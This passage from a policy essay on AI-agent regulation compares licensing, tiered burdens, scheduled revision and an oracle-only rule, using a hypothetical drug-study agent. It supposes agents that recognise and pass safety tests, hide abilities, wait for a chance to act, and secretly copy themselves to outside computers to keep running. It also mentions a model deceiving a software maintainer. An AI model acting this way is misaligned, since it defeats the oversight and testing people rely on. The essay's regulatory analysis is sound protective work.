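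### Permission on proof of safety

A stricter law could forbid a class of agents until someone proves them safe. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* (2026) proposes a federal law of this kind. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys certain systems and would ban the most dangerous ones outright. Some developers have asked for something similar. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree to limit how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase.

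How much a safety test proves depends on how often a dangerous agent would fail it. In the earlier example, 4% of the systems that the broad rule covered were dangerous, and a ban was worthwhile for any system with more than about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. Suppose an agent starts with a 4% chance and that safe agents always pass the test. If dangerous agents pass it with probability *q*, then the chance that an agent which has passed is dangerous is

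0.04*q* / (0.04*q* + 0.96)

If one dangerous agent in ten passes, the chance that an agent that passes is dangerous falls from 4% to about 0.4%, and the regulator can grant the licence. If half of them pass, it falls only to 2%. If a dangerous agent can recognise the test and always passes, as Cohen expects of very capable ones, the chance stays at 4%, however many tests the agent takes. A regulator who understands this would then refuse every licence based on behaviour, while one who doesn't would license any agent that passes, including the dangerous ones.

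A regulator might accept other evidence. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting MIRI's restrictions once alignment researchers have solved problems for years and agree on which methods work. They also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build advanced AI. These conditions apply to the whole field, so no single laboratory could meet them by doing its own work well. Scher and colleagues expect the halt might last for decades.

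Drafters must also decide how precisely to define what counts as proof. "The agent must be safe and secure" is a principle, while "the agent must pass the following 40 tests" is a rule. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, say that rules give more certainty and are easier to enforce, but become outdated quickly and can encourage box-ticking. They advise governments to begin mostly with principles, supervise developers closely and write more specific rules as they learn. Their advice assumes that leading developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. A university with one lawyer and a six-month grant may not be able to, so it would do better with the 40 tests, provided someone else ran them.

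### Burdens that rise with the evidence

A law doesn't have to choose between leaving a system alone and banning it. It could start with a light duty for many systems and add heavier ones as evidence of danger builds up:

| Evidence | Burden |
|---|---|
| The model is above a compute threshold | A public report and a yearly audit |
| Tests find a listed dangerous ability | Safeguards, and checks on who uses the model |
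| The agent evades oversight in a test or in use | No use without a regulator's permission |
| Nobody can show that people could stop the agent | A ban |

The lightest step has some support from both parties in the United States. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes a 2026 bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would require large frontier developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits.

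A ladder like this keeps the burdensome restrictions for systems that are more likely to be dangerous, but it has two gaps. Developers may avoid looking for evidence that would move their systems up a step, so the law would have to require the tests and let someone else run them. The evidence may also arrive too late, because a capable agent that has decided to wait would stay on the lowest step until it acted. The last step in the table deals with this second gap by reversing the burden of proof, which for the most capable agents amounts to Cohen's ban.

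### Scheduled revision

Arnold and Bernardo think a provision for updating it is perhaps the most important part of an AI law, because any threshold will become obsolete. Legislators often leave this provision out. The final version of SB 1047, California's 2024 AI bill, had no way to update its scope except to adjust for inflation.

They give three reasons why people resist updating. Companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will extend the law to things they never meant to cover, and agencies may lack the staff or knowledge to do it well. Fixed review dates and procedures help with the companies' concern, and money and access to experts help the agencies. For the legislators' concern, they recommend a purpose clause, which states the limits of any future change. For example, it might require the regulator to exclude models that it confidently believes "pose little or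 no material risk to public health and safety".

Such a purpose clause would help the drug study only if the regulator had confidence in the agent. If the regulator was unsure, the same clause could keep a ban in place for years. A legislature that wanted to avoid this could make restrictions expire unless the regulator renewed them and gave its reasons.

Arnold and Bernardo would treat open-source models similarly. The law could exempt them at first but allow restrictions later if the regulator showed that open models materially increased a particular risk, that lighter measures wouldn't be enough, and that the restriction was narrow.

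The reviews also need to be frequent. At the rate METR measured, the length of tasks that models can complete grows about tenfold in a year, so a threshold based on time horizons could be badly wrong before its first annual review. MIRI's thresholds would become outdated more slowly. If the number of training operations needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, a model trained at the monitoring threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> operations would match today's models at the prohibited level of 10<sup>24</sup> after a little over four years. An agency could lower both thresholds on a fixed schedule and let developers argue for a delay, which would at least make the changes predictable.

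Frequent revision gives lobbyists frequent opportunities too, and like Osogami's rising limit, it could reward a patient agent for behaving well.

### The case for one simple line

All these methods make a rule more complicated. In a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued for a much simpler rule for artificial general intelligence (AGI): "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." An AGI under this rule would be an oracle, which answers questions and leaves people to act on the answers, much like Bengio and Cohen's Scientist AI.

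Byrnes thought that outside auditors would have at least a chance of verifying compliance with this rule. Regulators who allowed some general agents would have to decide how cautious an agent must be, or how limited its effects, and he expected the resulting line to be blurred and unenforceable. He also thought it safer if converting a permitted system into a forbidden one took some technical work. If a company owns an agent that asks permission before it acts, a rogue employee could delete the part that asks. He expected turning an oracle into an agent to be harder, although he admitted that it was probably not very hard. Developers have since turned language models into agents with fairly simple software, so it seems to be fairly easy.

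His rule would outlaw only general agents that model the world and leave narrow robots and automated systems alone, though he wasn't sure exactly how to draw that line. He assumed that engineers could build an oracle that answers honestly, and he didn't claim that the rule would be easy to enforce or would remove every danger. In 2022 he added a note saying that the post was old, had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

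The rule would be practical for slow work. If the drug study needs 300 outside actions in each three-week round and each takes a staff member two minutes to carry out, the work takes ten hours per round. At that rate, a programming agent that takes 5,000 actions a day would need about 21 people working full time. Many companies would be tempted to cheat by writing a program that reads the screen and carries out the instructions on it. To prevent that, auditors would have to inspect all the software around the system as well as the system itself, which would make the rule less simple.

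People may also stop checking the answers. One reader replied to Byrnes that staff who are busy or afraid of blame could come to follow a system's recommendations automatically, so their involvement would make little difference.

The same reader expected companies to evade the limit that protects narrow AI. A company that had improved its system for years, with good results each time, would insist that the next upgrade was still narrow, especially if holding back would help a competitor. The reader quoted a 2012 paper by Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who asked how clever a telephone chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to be before a government banned it. They believed that narrow and general AI were different in principle but couldn't devise a rigorous test for the difference. Byrnes's rule therefore leaves unclear which systems count as general, even though it is clear about what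 a general system may do.

Widening the rule to cover narrow systems would remove that ambiguity, but it would turn many more people against it. Goertzel and Pitt thought it absurd that a government would force people back to the search engines of 1997. Reason has already attacked the Sanders–Casar bill for criminalising AI that people use now. A rule that allowed only pixels on a screen would also take away coding agents. Hardly anyone had one when Byrnes wrote, but programmers now use them every day and could vote against politicians who support such a rule.

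A simple rule still has an advantage where violations are easy to see. If a rule bars AI systems from sending their own orders to chemical suppliers, an auditor who finds a system doing so doesn't need to judge whether it was being cautious enough.

### The drug study under each rule

Suppose the laboratory's six-month study uses an agent built on one of the best general-purpose models, which its developer trained partly on outcomes. The agent searches databases, orders DNA strands from a supplier and revises its plan every three weeks. A second laboratory runs a study that looks the same, but its agent has learned to value staying in operation and would copy itself to an outside computer if it could go unnoticed.

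| Method | May the real study go ahead? | Who must prove what | How the dangerous agent might pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for medical research | Yes | The laboratory shows that its work is medical | Its work is also medical |
| Aguirre's three-part test | Probably not, unless the laboratory switches to a narrow model or puts people in charge of each step | The regulator shows that the agent has all three features | Its developer describes it as a narrow research tool |
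| MIRI's agreement | Yes, with an existing model | The owner of the chips shows that they are running a permitted model | It runs on the same permitted model |
| Two-stage rule | Yes, if the model passes or its developer adds enough safeguards | The developer submits the model for testing | It hides an ability, or runs on a model below the threshold |
| Rebuttable presumption | Yes, if someone rebuts it in time | The developer or laboratory shows that the agent is low-risk | It has a clean record |
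| Proof-of-safety licence | Only after approval | The developer shows that the agent is safe | It recognises the tests |
| Rising burdens | Yes, with reports, unless tests find something worse | The regulator shows that a heavier burden is justified | It behaves well until it sees a chance |
| Scheduled revision | Not until a review relaxes the ban | The regulator shows that the new limit fits the evidence | It gains from the good record of similar agents |
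| Byrnes's simple line | Yes, if staff carry out every action | An auditor checks that the system controls only a screen | It persuades staff to carry out a harmful step |

The table shows why it matters who has to prove what. The laboratory can easily show what it plans to study, who works there and which tools the agent can use. It can't show what values the model learned in training, because only the developer has the training records, and even the developer may not understand them. If a law requires the laboratory to prove that its agent is safe, an honest laboratory will probably fail, while a careless one may submit a confident report that nobody can check.

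It would be more sensible to divide the task between the developer and the laboratory. The developer could seek approval for the model and a standard version of the agent, much as an aircraft maker gets a design approved before airlines buy it. The laboratory would then have to show only that it was using the approved version with approved tools. Otherwise, every university running a similar study would have to repeat the same tests, and a licence that took three months to get would delay each of them by half the length of the study.

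Approval could also come with limits that make the two agents easier to tell apart. The laboratory could give its agent access to three databases and one supplier, and block everything else. The honest agent would lose very little. The dangerous one would have to break through the block to copy itself, and a separate computer could record the attempt. The supplier could check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. This would also catch a pharmacologist secretly making a toxin, whom a trusted-access scheme might miss if their credentials were good.

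These limits work only while the agent cannot get around them. An agent with access to a single supplier could try to deceive the supplier's staff, as Mythos 5 did with the software maintainer. Cohen's ban is meant for agents that would succeed. Exempting the drug study would not make such an agent safe to run, so a drafter who wants to save the study has to change the agent, for example by using a less capable model or an oracle.
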